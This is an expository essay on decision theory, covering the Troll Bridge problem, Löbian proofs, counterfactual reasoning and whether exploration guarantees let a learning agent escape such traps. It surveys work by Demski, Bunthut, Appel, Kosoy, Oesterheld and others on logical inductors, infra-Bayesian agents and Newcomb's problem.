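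If the policy is "stay off the bridge" and the payoffs −10, 0 and 10 are rescaled to 0, 0.5 and 1, then with ε = 0.1 the agent gives hell a probability of 10/11 and values any deviation at no more than about 0.09. It expects 0.5 from staying off, so it never crosses. This happens even though the agent values information, has proved nothing about itself, and gives a safe crossing positive probability in its prior. The bound is the same at every discount factor, so making the agent more patient doesn't help. Leike and Hutter also note that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes but generally not of those it doesn't take. They mention two known remedies, adding an exploration component and making the agent optimistic about what it hasn't tried.

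This is consistent with the theorem about Bayesian agents. The dogmatic prior gives every computable environment positive probability, but the class of all computable environments contains traps and is not learnable.

Demski sees two ways to handle traps in a theorem. The weaker version assumes that the environment has no traps and that the agent's logical inductor is almost certain of this from the start. The stronger one assumes nothing about the agent's starting beliefs, and would show that a belief in traps is in some sense the only thing that can keep the agent from exploring enough. As a stretch goal, he would also like to use human feedback about which actions are traps.

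He thought the conditions for learning were still wide open in infra-Bayesianism, a related theory in which an agent plans for the worst case that its hypotheses allow. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on that theory, replied that something like "there are no traps" is clearly sufficient. In her simplest case, the agent has a finite set of hypotheses, and under each one time divides into episodes with nothing carried over between them. The agent can then treat the hypotheses as options and use a standard algorithm to learn which to follow.

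Whether there is a trap can also depend on how one describes the agent's uncertainty. In reply to Appel, a commenter described an action that leads to heaven with probability 70% and hell with probability 30%, while the alternative gives a 50% chance of each. If chance decides the outcome, the first action is better, and the best policy has no regret. If the outcome is already fixed but the agent doesn't know it, the same probabilities describe a set of environments with traps. A rule that the agent must try everything would be bad advice under either description.

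### Feedback and the agent's picture of the world

The agent must also learn the results of its experiments, because crossing infinitely often would teach it nothing if it never found out that it had crossed safely. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* suggests assuming, as in reinforcement learning, that the agent sees a reward each round and discounts later ones. Demski would like to allow other kinds of utility, which the agent learns about gradually.

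The theorem about Bayesian agents also assumes that the agent gives positive probability to the true environment, a condition known as realizability. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes what can go wrong without it. An agent chooses between two actions, one of which gives less reward, and its choice has no effect on what it observes. Its observations spell out a message in Morse code, which promises a long run of rewards if the agent takes the less rewarding action until a certain date. When the date passes and the promised rewards don't come, a new message apologises for the lie and makes the same offer with a later date.

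For each date, the agent has a hypothesis on which that message is true, and every other hypothesis makes such a message very unlikely. So whenever a new message appears, the agent concludes that it is probably true. None of the agent's hypotheses contains a trap, and the class is learnable. Yet with a suitable prior, the agent spends a substantial part of its expected lifetime continuing to take the action that lowers its reward. It makes plenty of observations but draws the wrong conclusion from them, because it has no hypothesis on which the messages are repeatedly false.

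Demski thinks a logical inductor may need less than realizability, because its traders can learn a regularity without a complete model of the world. It may only need some trader that can track the environment sufficiently well. His example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that predicts the agent's decision perfectly but cannot predict a separate random device. The agent chooses from a finite list of ways to use the device, such as "always rock" or "each move a third of the time", the second of which is the best on the list.

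He suggests a proof using a trader who bets that no option does better than the even mixture in the long run. If this trader loses money, the opponent is playing badly and the agent is doing better than the even mixture would. If the trader makes money, the agent learns to use the even mixture. He recognizes that the argument still lacks a proof that the opponent can't gain by losing on purpose for a while to mislead the agent.

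### Learning in Newcomb's problem

The last condition is that payoffs must not depend on the agent's choice the way they do in Newcomb's problem. Demski thinks permissive CDT probably needs this assumption. He shows why with a repeated version of the small Newcomb's problem from the Dutch book example, in which the predictor is perfect, the open box holds $1, and the closed box holds either $10 or nothing.

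Two hypotheses about the payoffs compete in the agent's market. Under the physical hypothesis, the choice can't affect what is in the closed box. If p is the probability that the agent will take only the closed box, then taking only that box would pay 10p and taking both would pay 1 + 10p. Under the logical hypothesis, taking only the closed box would pay 10 and taking both would pay 1. The logical hypothesis gives the correct payoff for whichever choice the agent makes, so one would expect traders who rely on it to get rich.

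Suppose the physical hypothesis dominates the market at first. If everyone can foresee that the agent will take both boxes, then p is close to 0, and both hypotheses predict a payoff of about $1. They disagree only about the option the agent won't take, so the payoff doesn't help decide between them.

The hypotheses differ more usefully when the market can't tell what the agent will do. At p = 0.5 their values differ in the way that the Dutch book exploited:

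| | Physical hypothesis | Logical hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Taking only the closed box | $5 | $10 |
| Taking both boxes | $6 | $1 |

A trader who relies on the logical hypothesis buys a share in the payoff of taking only the closed box for $5 and sells a share in the payoff of taking both boxes for $6. If the agent takes only the closed box and gets $10, the first share rises to $10 and the trader gains $5. But this payoff also shows that the closed box was full. Under the physical hypothesis, which still dominates the market, taking both boxes would then have paid $11, so the second share rises to $11 and the trader loses $5. If the agent takes both boxes instead, the shares fall to $0 and $1, and the trader loses $5 on the first and gains $5 on the second.

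At these prices the trader breaks even whatever the agent does. Trading unequal numbers of the two shares doesn't help. Both always move by the same amount, so the trader would only be betting on which choice the agent makes. The agent can take each option many times, get $10 from one and $1 from the other, and still believe after every round that taking both boxes would have paid a dollar more. No observation refutes this belief, because the agent never sees the payoff of the option it didn't take.

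Demski reached the same conclusion without working out the trades, and left open whether the trader breaks even or loses money. He has not proved that the physical hypothesis survives for ever, but he told a commenter that he had tried and failed to show that it wouldn't. If the market refunded bets about the untaken option, as it would under his conditional contracts, the trader would gain $5 either way and the physical hypothesis would lose money. He therefore expects that a theory with such contracts could do without the condition about Newcomb's problem.

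Eisenstat at one point defended the agent that never learns. This agent takes only the closed box when it wants information. It could therefore suppose that the predictor rewards it for experimenting, and would leave the box empty if it made the same choice for the money. No experiment could refute this. Demski grants that an agent with this belief cannot learn, but he does not think that justifies a learning rule that protects the physical hypothesis for ever. An agent also has to be able to learn by experiment that a $10 bill is worth more than a $5 bill.

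Ordinary reinforcement learners have trouble with such problems too. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) summarise a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about environments that respond to an agent's policy. In these environments, agents that learn the values of actions can settle only on ratifiable policies, and may never settle on the best one. A policy is ratifiable if every action it chooses is optimal given that the agent has that policy. Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent that evaluates whole policies, and it found the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. Their experiment used simple problems in which nothing carries over between rounds, so it does not establish that such agents learn in general.

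### Guarantees about payoffs

One commenter doubted that any optimality result could help, because if rationality is relative to an agent's own beliefs, every method is optimal by its own prior, and the result offers no protection against a bad prior. Demski agreed that many optimality results have this flaw. AIXI, for example, always takes the action that is best by its own beliefs, which he thinks hardly guarantees any reward. He preferred infra-Bayesian results, which allow hypotheses that describe the world only partly. If the world fits one of the agent's hypotheses, the agent eventually does at least as well as that hypothesis implies it can.

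Kosoy and Pathak (2026) prove a result of this kind in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. In each of T rounds, a learner picks one of many options. The true hypothesis, which the learner doesn't know, assigns each option a set of probability distributions over outcomes, and an adversary may choose any distribution from the set. The learner's regret is the gap between its total reward and the best total it could have guaranteed if it had known the hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. For a class of problems with linear rewards and constraints, they give a polynomial-time learner whose regret grows roughly as √T, so its average regret per round tends to zero. They also show that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, which suggests that no efficient learner exists for them.

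A simpler learner in the same paper shows how such a method explores. It keeps an estimate of which average outcomes are possible for each option. If the estimate allows no outcome for some option, the learner plays that option to learn about it. Otherwise it plays the option with the best estimated worst case. The estimate starts out too narrow and grows as results come in, so the learner tends to overrate unfamiliar options and therefore try them. Once an option no longer looks best, the learner may never return to it. Kosoy and Pathak point out that their learner may never fully learn the true hypothesis and doesn't need to, since it can ignore possibilities that the adversary never uses.

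Some hypotheses in this line of work don't cover every action. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) describes a class in which each hypothesis recommends one action in each state. The hypothesis sets a minimum for the expected value of that action and leaves the results of all other actions unconstrained.

A payoff guarantee such as vanishing average regret would be enough to get an agent across the bridge. If crossing yields 10 and staying off yields 0, the agent has to cross in nearly every round. But the theorems that provide this guarantee assume a true hypothesis that covers every option, including the ones the learner never picks. This assumption fits the textbook picture of choice, in which the agent is outside the world. For an agent that is part of the world, the dispute is over what would happen if it took an action that it doesn't take.

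### Agents that must test what they reject

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid that assumption. Their agent faces a series of decisions, and the only reward that exists in each round is the one it actually gets. In every round the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many hypotheses compete for its attention. Each recommends an option in every round and gives a number, which the paper calls its promise, for the reward that the option will bring. A rational agent must meet two requirements:

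1. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have good evidence against it. To get this evidence, the agent tests the hypothesis by doing what it recommends. The rewards in these tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

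At the bridge, with the payoffs rescaled as before, consider an agent that always stays off and estimates 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends crossing and promises 1 outbids this estimate in every round, so the second requirement forces the agent to test it by crossing. If the bridge holds in every test, the agent receives the promised reward each time and may reject the hypothesis only finitely often. From some point on, it must therefore estimate 1. By the first requirement, its average reward must also tend to 1, and only crossing gives that reward.

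The Löbian proof can't prevent these tests. A hypothesis that relied on the proof would recommend staying off the bridge and promise 0.5, but the agent must still test a hypothesis that promises more. The result depends on the bridge holding when the agent crosses as a test, and the bridge would not hold if the troll punished exploration.

The general theorem concerns any series of decisions in which the agent can efficiently pick out an option and compute a minimum reward for it. If the option gives at least this minimum whenever the agent takes it, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average minimum. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, taking only the closed box pays $10 every time, so the theorem applies and the agent learns to take only that box. It can't keep a bad habit by believing that the other choice would have paid $11, because the theory doesn't include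 what an untaken option would have paid.

Oesterheld and colleagues leave the rewards of untaken options undefined because counting them can make low regret impossible for an agent without a source of randomness. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the agent takes, the other would have paid more, but an agent that meets their two requirements learns to take the 0.5.

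They also prove that such agents are computable, although they need slightly more computing time than the hypotheses they consider. The construction is an auction in which each hypothesis bids up to the reward it promises or its current wealth, whichever is less. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid, and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance that shrinks over time but adds up to infinity, so even one with a terrible record can eventually bid enough to be tested again.

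These tests can be rare. In one of the paper's schedules, the first hypothesis on the list gets an allowance of 1/n in round n, which adds up to about 14.4 over a million rounds. Suppose this hypothesis recommends crossing and the bridge blows up every time. It has to bid more than 0.5 to beat a bid of 0.5 for staying off, and it loses the whole bid each time, so its allowance covers at most 28 tests in a million rounds.

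This is the closest proved result to the guarantee that Demski wants, and he co-wrote it. It does not require the agent to take every option infinitely often, since an option may go untested if no hypothesis recommends it with a high enough promised reward. The reason for testing also differs from his 2021 proposal. The agent aims only at the current round's reward, and it tests hypotheses because the definition requires it to, not because it expects to gain from the information. The theory allows later decisions to depend on earlier choices, but the testing requirement ignores this. If a hypothesis kept promising a reward of 1 for pressing the button that destroys the world, the agent would have to press it.

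The agent doesn't respect logic in Demski's sense either. Its estimates are not probabilities for statements, and a proof affects its choices only through hypotheses that use it. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether one could strengthen their requirements so that the agent's estimates also fit together as a logical inductor's prices do. They conjecture, but have not proved, that one could build their kind of agent from a logical inductor with random or pseudorandom choices.

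## Whether the guarantee blocks troll-style arguments in general

Demski wants the guarantee to cover arguments that nobody has thought of yet, so the original bridge alone isn't a sufficient test. The guarantee easily succeeds in a repeated 5-and-10 problem, because an agent that occasionally takes the $10 bill sees that it got $10, and a sound logic can't prove that it got nothing in those rounds.

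*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) treats spurious proofs and Troll Bridge as a dilemma for an agent that finds a proof, in its own logic, that it will take a certain action. An agent that goes along with such proofs is vulnerable to spurious ones, while an agent willing to defy them, as the chicken rule requires, is vulnerable to the troll. The guarantee is much less effective against trolls than against spurious proofs, especially when someone redesigns the troll for a particular agent.

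### A troll aimed at the counterfactuals

Demski's agent crosses the bridge because a proof in PA doesn't change its counterfactual expectation. Bunthut, in *All of Bunthut's Comments + Replies*, worries that whatever produces that expectation may work enough like logic for a troll to exploit. In the full version of the argument, a system X produces the counterfactuals, the agent takes the action for which X proves the best result, and the troll blows up the bridge if X is inconsistent.

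Let P be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", where "if" is X's own counterfactual conditional. The argument takes place inside X:

1. Suppose X proves P.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. According to its code, the agent crosses only if X proves that crossing gives 10 or that crossing gives 0.
4. X has then proved two different payoffs for crossing, so X is inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
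6. So if X proves P, then crossing gives −10, which is what P states.
7. By Löb's theorem, X proves P.
8. X also proves that staying off gives 0. Unless X really is inconsistent, the agent stays off.

(Bunthut supposes the crossing first, as Demski did in his original proof. The order above avoids the difficulty that Stuart found there.)

Step 4 had a gap in the PA version, and whether the gap returns here depends on X's conditional. If every conditional with a false first part is true in X, as in PA, the chicken rule closes the gap as before. If X rules out one action having two different results, the conflicting claims already contradict each other and step 4 needs no repair. So making X's conditional more sensible in this way doesn't stop the argument.

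Keeping X formally separate from PA doesn't block troll-style arguments either. X's conclusions still determine what the agent does, and Bunthut argues that the problem returns as soon as X can represent that fact. The problem can arise even if X isn't a system of proofs, because anything that ends up working much like logic has a property much like inconsistency, and a troll can react to that property.

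The guarantee gives no protection here. PA can check X's proof of P and then prove that the agent crosses only if X is inconsistent, and so that crossing gives −10. The agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations are then both −10, so it lacks the disagreement that Demski expects to make it test crossing.

### What X would have to lack

Demski replied that the argument fails if X is extremely weak. He said he had always planned for X to be that weak, because the subjective theory allows counterfactuals to violate even logic.

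A weak X blocks the argument at step 6. Steps 1 to 5 suppose that the agent crosses and derive a payoff of −10. To reach P, X has to turn that derivation into a counterfactual, but Demski's one axiom only allows the inference from B and "A would be the case if B were" to A. Without a rule for turning derivations into counterfactuals, X cannot derive the premise that Löb's theorem needs, even if the theorem holds for X.

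One could instead look for an X to which Löb's theorem doesn't apply. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) gives the conditions under which the theorem holds in a logic of knowledge or belief. The logic must be able to express self-referential sentences, and "the agent accepts" must obey the same three rules that □ obeys in PA. To avoid the theorem, X would have to be unable to form such sentences, combine the things it accepts, or always recognise what it accepts. Any of these would be a handicap in a system that has to work out the results of the agent's own actions.

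Ahrenbach shows that Löb's theorem breaks the standard logics of knowledge and belief. S5, the most common logic of knowledge, has an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. The agent therefore knows, for every P, that if it knows P then P is true. By Löb's theorem, it then knows every P, including the false ones. KD45, the most common logic of belief, breaks down in a similar way because it requires beliefs to be consistent. Ahrenbach refuses to ban self-reference, since people reason about self-referential sentences all the time, and instead proposes two weaker sets of axioms that avoid the collapse.

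These logics offer limited help with the troll bridge because they address a different problem. Ahrenbach wants an agent to trust its own knowledge without contradiction, but the troll argument doesn't depend on X being trustworthy. A designer can also choose the axioms for a belief operator, but not for provability. If X contains PA and its counterfactuals come from proofs, then provability in X, which the troll can react to, satisfies all of Löb's conditions, whatever axioms govern the agent's beliefs.

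Giving up Löb's theorem everywhere would also have a drawback. Ahrenbach points to work in which agents, such as FairBot playing against its copy, cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the theorem holds for them. Demski's weak conditional is more selective, since the agent can keep using Löb's theorem in its beliefs.

Bunthut saw little point in the two layers, because if X avoids the troll by omitting some step that PA allows, one could use a logic without that step for everything. This overlooks Demski's aim of keeping an agent whose beliefs fully respect proofs. Bunthut also thought that a counterfactual world should contain whatever we can infer about it, which is a harder objection to answer. An agent that has worked out that a bridge can't bear its weight should conclude that crossing would end badly. A very weak X doesn't supply that conclusion, so the agent has to learn to draw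 it.

### What the agent might learn

Demski admitted this is a serious concern. A logical induction market with no deductive process doesn't seem to have a Troll Bridge problem, because it contains no logic, but it becomes vulnerable if it comes to assign high probability to something like PA. Demski said his own proposal is similar, and that a bad initial distribution of wealth among the traders could make it vulnerable again.

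Traders who apply proofs to counterfactuals could get rich because they are usually right about loads and materials. When a Löbian proof appears, they would bet on it too. If the agent then stays off the bridge, a conditional contract refunds their money, so they lose nothing by being wrong.

Here the guarantee could help, because strong belief still leaves some doubt, and a patient agent needs only a little doubt to try crossing. But the traders' record on ordinary bridges keeps improving, and the market may give them more weight as it does. At any fixed discount factor, the agent stops testing once too little doubt remains, and nobody has shown that the doubt shrinks slowly enough for testing to continue.

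When Demski spoke of a bad initial distribution, Bunthut asked why a good one should exist. A good learning method, with the right prior, should learn to make the inferences we consider good. We can't point to a bad inference in the troll argument, and more data wouldn't help us find one. So a method that learns to reason well should learn to accept the argument. If we knew which step was wrong, we could tell the agent directly and wouldn't need it to learn.

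Demski thought Bunthut was asking for two incompatible things: first a method that rules out the bad argument, then one that doesn't restrict the agent too much. Bunthut denied this and said a method requiring no learning would be great. Demski also held that the bad inference is the step to a counterfactual. His example of a good prior puts a lot of weight on crossing being worth +10, which experience then confirms, and involves no delusion about the world.

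Bunthut accepted that this agent succeeds, but argued that a pessimistic agent that expects −10 and stays off the bridge is also right, because the bridge would blow up if that agent crossed. So we can't say that the pessimist merely lacks evidence, and Demski has no rule for choosing priors that would pick the optimist.

### Trolls that punish exploration

The pessimist could cross as an experiment, but a troll can react to that as well. Appel goes through the standard ways of exploring and finds a troll for most of them:

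- Some agents choose at random a small part of the time. The troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses on one of those occasions.
- Some agents overestimate the value of actions they have rarely taken, and also go back to neglected actions at a rate that falls over time. The troll waits for an agent that begins with a low estimate for crossing, and blows up the bridge whenever one of these mechanisms makes it cross.
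- Some agents give each action a score, made up of its expected reward plus a bonus for what the agent would learn. The troll blows up the bridge whenever the bonus for crossing exceeds some limit.

In each case the agent can settle on staying off the bridge. The troll that reacts to the bonus matters most for Demski's proposal, which relies on agents that explore for the value of information.

The following calculation, which is not Appel's, shows how hard it is to get past such a troll. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent assigns probability q to the hypothesis that every crossing yields 10 and probability 1 − q to the hypothesis that every crossing yields −10. The troll blows up the bridge if the information the agent would gain by crossing is worth more than 1.

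If q is 5%, the agent expects to lose 9 on the first crossing. But if the bridge is good, learning this is worth 10 in every later round, or 990 in total. The expected value of the information is 0.05 × 990 = 49.5, which exceeds the expected loss, so the agent crosses. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent concludes that crossing is always bad and never tries again.

An agent that starts with q at 95% does no better. It expects to gain 9 from the first crossing, so it would cross without any bonus. But by crossing it also learns whether to stop, which would save it 10 a round if the bridge is bad. That information is again worth 0.05 × 990 = 49.5, and the troll blows up the bridge. Only an agent that starts about 99.9% sure of a safe crossing gets across. At a discount factor of 0.999, it has to be about 99.99% sure. Demski's guarantee depends on the agent being patient, but a more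 patient agent needs more initial confidence to get past this troll.

Appel initially thought that Thompson sampling might be an exception, but then saw how to build a troll for it. An agent that uses this method draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, then takes the action that is best if that hypothesis is true. A commenter objected that the agent still randomises, over beliefs instead of actions, so the troll problem still arises. Appel replied that the troll relies on the agent having two separate reasons to cross, thinking it best and exploring, whereas Thompson sampling has only one procedure for choosing actions. The troll he then found blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses even though crossing isn't the action the agent ranks highest overall.

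Appel calls such environments unfair, which is a reasonable defence of an agent that fails in them. But the agent still stays off for ever, and the guarantee doesn't apply to these environments without a further condition that an action must have the same results whether the agent takes it as a test or for its own sake. Demski doesn't list this condition separately. His condition about Newcomb's problem might cover it, but he hopes to drop that condition.

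One could also try to make the agent stop exploring where exploring does harm. Appel expects that an agent able to rewrite itself would remove its exploration steps, since they would eventually lead it into a disaster. A commenter disagreed, because an agent might see that it needs the chicken rule to reason about its options at all. They found it somewhat plausible that an agent could build on the chicken rule and still decide not to use it in cases like Troll Bridge. Nobody has worked out such an agent, and it would lose the guarantee at the bridge where it stopped exploring.

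### Infinitely many crossings of the wrong kind

Demski described the failure at the bridge as a failure to learn the empirical distribution. The repeated problem, in which the troll punishes forced exploration, shows that an agent can learn this distribution and still fail. If the agent crosses in 1% of rounds, always by exploring, it has seen about 100 explosions after 10,000 rounds. If it runs forever, it crosses infinitely often, and every crossing matches its expectation of −10.

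This agent has everything the guarantee promises. It can carry on after an explosion, so explosions are not traps, and it sees the result of every crossing. But none of its crossings happened because crossing looked better, so it has never observed the result of crossing for that reason.

The agent can't easily arrange such an observation. It can cross because crossing looks better only if it already expects a good result. If it crosses to find out whether the result would be good, it is exploring, and the troll blows up the bridge.

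Demski has described the same obstacle in a discussion with Bunthut about FixDT, a decision theory in which an agent chooses among beliefs that make themselves true, called fixed points. "I cross and it goes well" and "I stay off because crossing goes badly" are both fixed points at a bridge with this troll. Demski argued that exploration can't confirm a fixed point that the agent didn't already believe in, unless the agent violates its own constraints on belief while exploring.

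Bunthut didn't think this was a real problem, arguing that people have the same limitation. If doing a handstand under a full moon with a burning banknote between one's toes created utopia, people could find out but wouldn't, because they stick to what they believe is best. Demski accepted the comparison and said that such difficulties may be "just the way it is". Bunthut later suggested that an agent might revise its beliefs about an untried fixed point using what it had learned by exploring elsewhere. Demski regarded the obstacle as fundamental and invited Bunthut to try to prove the suggestion.

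The handstand comparison makes ignorance look more acceptable than it is at the bridge. Nobody has a reason to expect any particular result from the handstand, but the agent at the bridge may know the troll's rule, which plainly implies that a deliberate crossing is safe if PA is consistent. To use the rule, the agent must reason from it to a counterfactual without the Löbian proof blocking the inference, and no amount of testing can replace that reasoning.

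### A predictor that rewards only exploration

The opposite environment is the one in Eisenstat's defence of the agent that never learns in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor fills the closed box only if the agent takes it alone as an experiment. Taken together with the bridge, this gives four environments that an agent can't tell apart by tests alone:

| Environment | Result as a test | Result when chosen for its own sake |
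|---|---|---|
| Bridge that always collapses | −10 | −10 |
| Troll that punishes exploration | −10 | +10 |
| Ordinary Newcomb's problem, closed box only | $10 | $10 |
| Predictor that rewards only exploration, closed box only | $10 | $0 |

An agent that generalises from its tests is right about the collapsing bridge and the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and wrong about the other two. After getting $10 in every test, it starts taking only the closed box for the money, finds the box empty, and can correct itself. But after an explosion in every test, it never chooses to cross, so it never discovers its mistake.

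Demski asks whether a learning rule that handles the ordinary Newcomb's problem would behave badly with the predictor that rewards only exploration. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he suspects that agents following restrictive CDT, the theory he hopes to build, might be unable to take this predictor seriously as a hypothesis. Agents following permissive CDT can. Neither kind of agent could learn which predictor it faces, but the permissive agent might do better if it happened to start with the right belief. It would then take both boxes and get a guaranteed $1, instead of taking only the closed box and finding it empty. Demski calls this winning the "correct-belief lottery".

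This gives permissive CDT a small advantage. A more flexible prior has a drawback, because an agent that readily supposes that tests are unrepresentative can explain away any result it dislikes. It could take the $10 bill as an experiment, receive $10, and still believe that the bill would have been worthless if it had wanted the money.

### Decisions that come only once

The guarantee applies to behavior over many rounds. If the agent will meet a single bridge and then nothing like it, it has no later rounds in which to use what it learns by crossing, so that information is worthless. An agent that expects −10 from crossing therefore stays off the bridge, and no long-run result rules this out.

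A commenter on Appel's post suggested that an agent could still learn from others, and that most of the exploration a logical inductor learns from happens in the lives of similar but simpler agents. In the commenter's example, an agent with a brain of size 10^1000 faces a single 5-and-10 problem. It can simulate someone with a brain of size 10^999 facing the same problem to see how the choice affects the payoff. Each agent has some chance of exploring and doing itself lasting harm, but only a few will. Appel replied that in the standard version of LIDT, an agent explores infinitely often over its whole existence, and that learning from others might help it learn faster but wouldn't reduce how much it explores.

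The idea seems sound for the $10 bill, because a simulated agent takes the bill and receives $10, and the larger agent has no reason to expect a different result. The bridge is a harder case. If the simpler agents reason like the larger one, they also refuse to cross, or cross only when they explore. If they cross because they haven't yet found the Löbian proof, their success may not carry over to an agent that has found it.

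Learning from simpler agents would make some traps less dangerous, because a simulated explosion doesn't harm the agent running the simulation. But the simulation has to include the world as well as the agent, so an agent that doesn't know whether a bridge is sound can't find out by simulating its own crossing.

Appel is fairly optimistic about traps in the physical world, because he thinks most of them leave evidence elsewhere. We can learn from smaller tests and models that firing a whole nuclear arsenal is dangerous. A particle accelerator might destroy the universe by triggering vacuum collapse, but experiments at lower energies could presumably reveal the physics responsible. A hypothesis could keep an agent away from a harmless action only if it made that action a trap and otherwise agreed with everything the agent can observe. Appel expects such a hypothesis to start with a low probability,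 since it needs an extra physical law that applies only to that action.

In reply, a commenter described a case in which no safe evidence is available. In this case, a controlled collapse of the vacuum is the only way to escape the eventual heat death of the universe, but the experiments needed to make it safe could themselves set off an uncontrolled collapse. The commenter thought this was consistent with known physics. Waiting longer would not make the experiments safe, but an agent that assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes could still choose the best gamble.

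Appel's point about low probability also doesn't help against a Löbian proof. The agent avoids crossing the bridge because of a short proof, not an elaborate physical hypothesis, and complexity penalties don't apply to proofs.

Both Appel and Demski consider having the agent ask a human. In the method Appel favours, the agent lets a human choose whenever it suspects that an action may be a trap, and defers less often as it learns. Demski adds that a human could tell the agent what would have happened if it had acted differently, which it can never observe for itself. Either would help with a single decision if the human knows the answer, but the agent would then depend on the human's judgement of the troll rather than on any guarantee of its own.

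### Whether the guarantee is a separate safeguard

In the form Demski proposes, the guarantee is not a separate safeguard, because a Löbian proof that determines the agent's counterfactuals also removes the doubt that would lead the agent to test. The troll aimed at X is a case where loose counterfactuals fail, and the guarantee fails too.

The two ideas still have to be combined. Loose counterfactuals allow an agent to cross but don't help one that starts out expecting −10 from crossing. If that agent keeps some doubt and is patient enough, testing can correct its expectation. Demski's combination could therefore let agents cross under most starting beliefs instead of only some, as long as the troll doesn't punish the test.

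A proved theorem would still refute any argument that the agent avoids an option forever, even if PA itself can't prove the theorem, because the theorem would be true and PA proves only truths. But proving the theorem requires showing that no argument available to the agent, including a Löbian one, can stop it from testing, so one can't assume the guarantee in order to block Löbian arguments.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's agent has a more independent safeguard, because its definition requires it to run tests regardless of any proof. But it doesn't respect logic in Demski's sense, and trolls that punish tests can still defeat it.

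Another possibility is to use agents that don't reason logically. Demski said it isn't obvious how to pose an interesting Troll Bridge problem for an infra-Bayesian agent. Kosoy suggested studying the problem with a version of infra-Bayesianism that includes modal logic, but did not know what would come of it.

### Doubts about optimality results

Bunthut's scepticism about optimality results goes further than the complaint that every method is optimal by its own prior. A subjectivist uses their own prior beliefs to judge methods. If a standard of optimality required a method that looked worse by those beliefs, the subjectivist would reject the standard and keep the beliefs. A favourable result therefore shouldn't make anyone more confident, since an unfavourable one would have changed nothing.

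Demski answered that this describes optimality results done badly. He thinks the habit of dismissing outside standards as a frequentist's mistake has blinded Bayesians, though he admits that the standards proposed for CDT and EDT don't help decide between them. His example of a better standard is Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that uses every computable hypothesis. It is guaranteed never to do much worse than any computable predictor, so the guarantee compares it with other predictors and doesn't just restate its own beliefs.

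Demski has the stronger argument about the guarantee. Whether an agent crosses infinitely often is a fact about its behavior, and an agent can fail to cross infinitely often while following its own beliefs perfectly. A subjectivist who learned that a method can keep an agent off a safe bridge forever would have a reason to look for another method.

Bunthut also said that optimality results don't protect an agent against mistakes about what the world contains, and the exploration-punishing troll is an example. If none of an agent's hypotheses distinguishes an exploratory crossing from a deliberate one, it will conclude from its record of explosions that crossing blows up the bridge. It may satisfy every theorem about learning from observed frequencies and still never learn that it could have crossed safely.

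The table lists the main kinds of argument or problem, the assumption that would deal with each, and how much anyone has proved:

| Argument or problem | Assumption that blocks it | Is it proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious proof in a repeated 5-and-10 problem | The agent must test hypotheses that promise more than its estimate | Yes, for the agent of Oesterheld and colleagues, which doesn't respect logic |
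| Löbian proof in PA at the bridge | Counterfactuals don't have to follow proofs | Only as an informal argument, for an agent whose expectations Demski chose |
| Troll aimed at X | X can't turn a derivation into a counterfactual | The argument given fails without that step, but nobody has constructed a useful X of this kind |
| An agent that learns to trust a logic like PA | Its starting beliefs leave lasting doubt, and it is patient enough | No, and nobody has specified the beliefs |
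| Troll that punishes exploration | Tests have the same results as deliberate choices | No, because the troll violates the assumption |
| Predictor that rewards only exploration | Tests have the same results as deliberate choices | No, because the predictor violates the assumption |
| A single decision | The agent can learn from similar, simpler agents | No, a commenter suggested it informally |
| Traps | There are none, or a human can identify them | Only in part: theorems cover ordinary Bayesian agents in learnable environments, not Demski's agent |
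| Troll that punishes every departure from proofs | None | No, and Demski considers this an impossible problem, not a dilemma |
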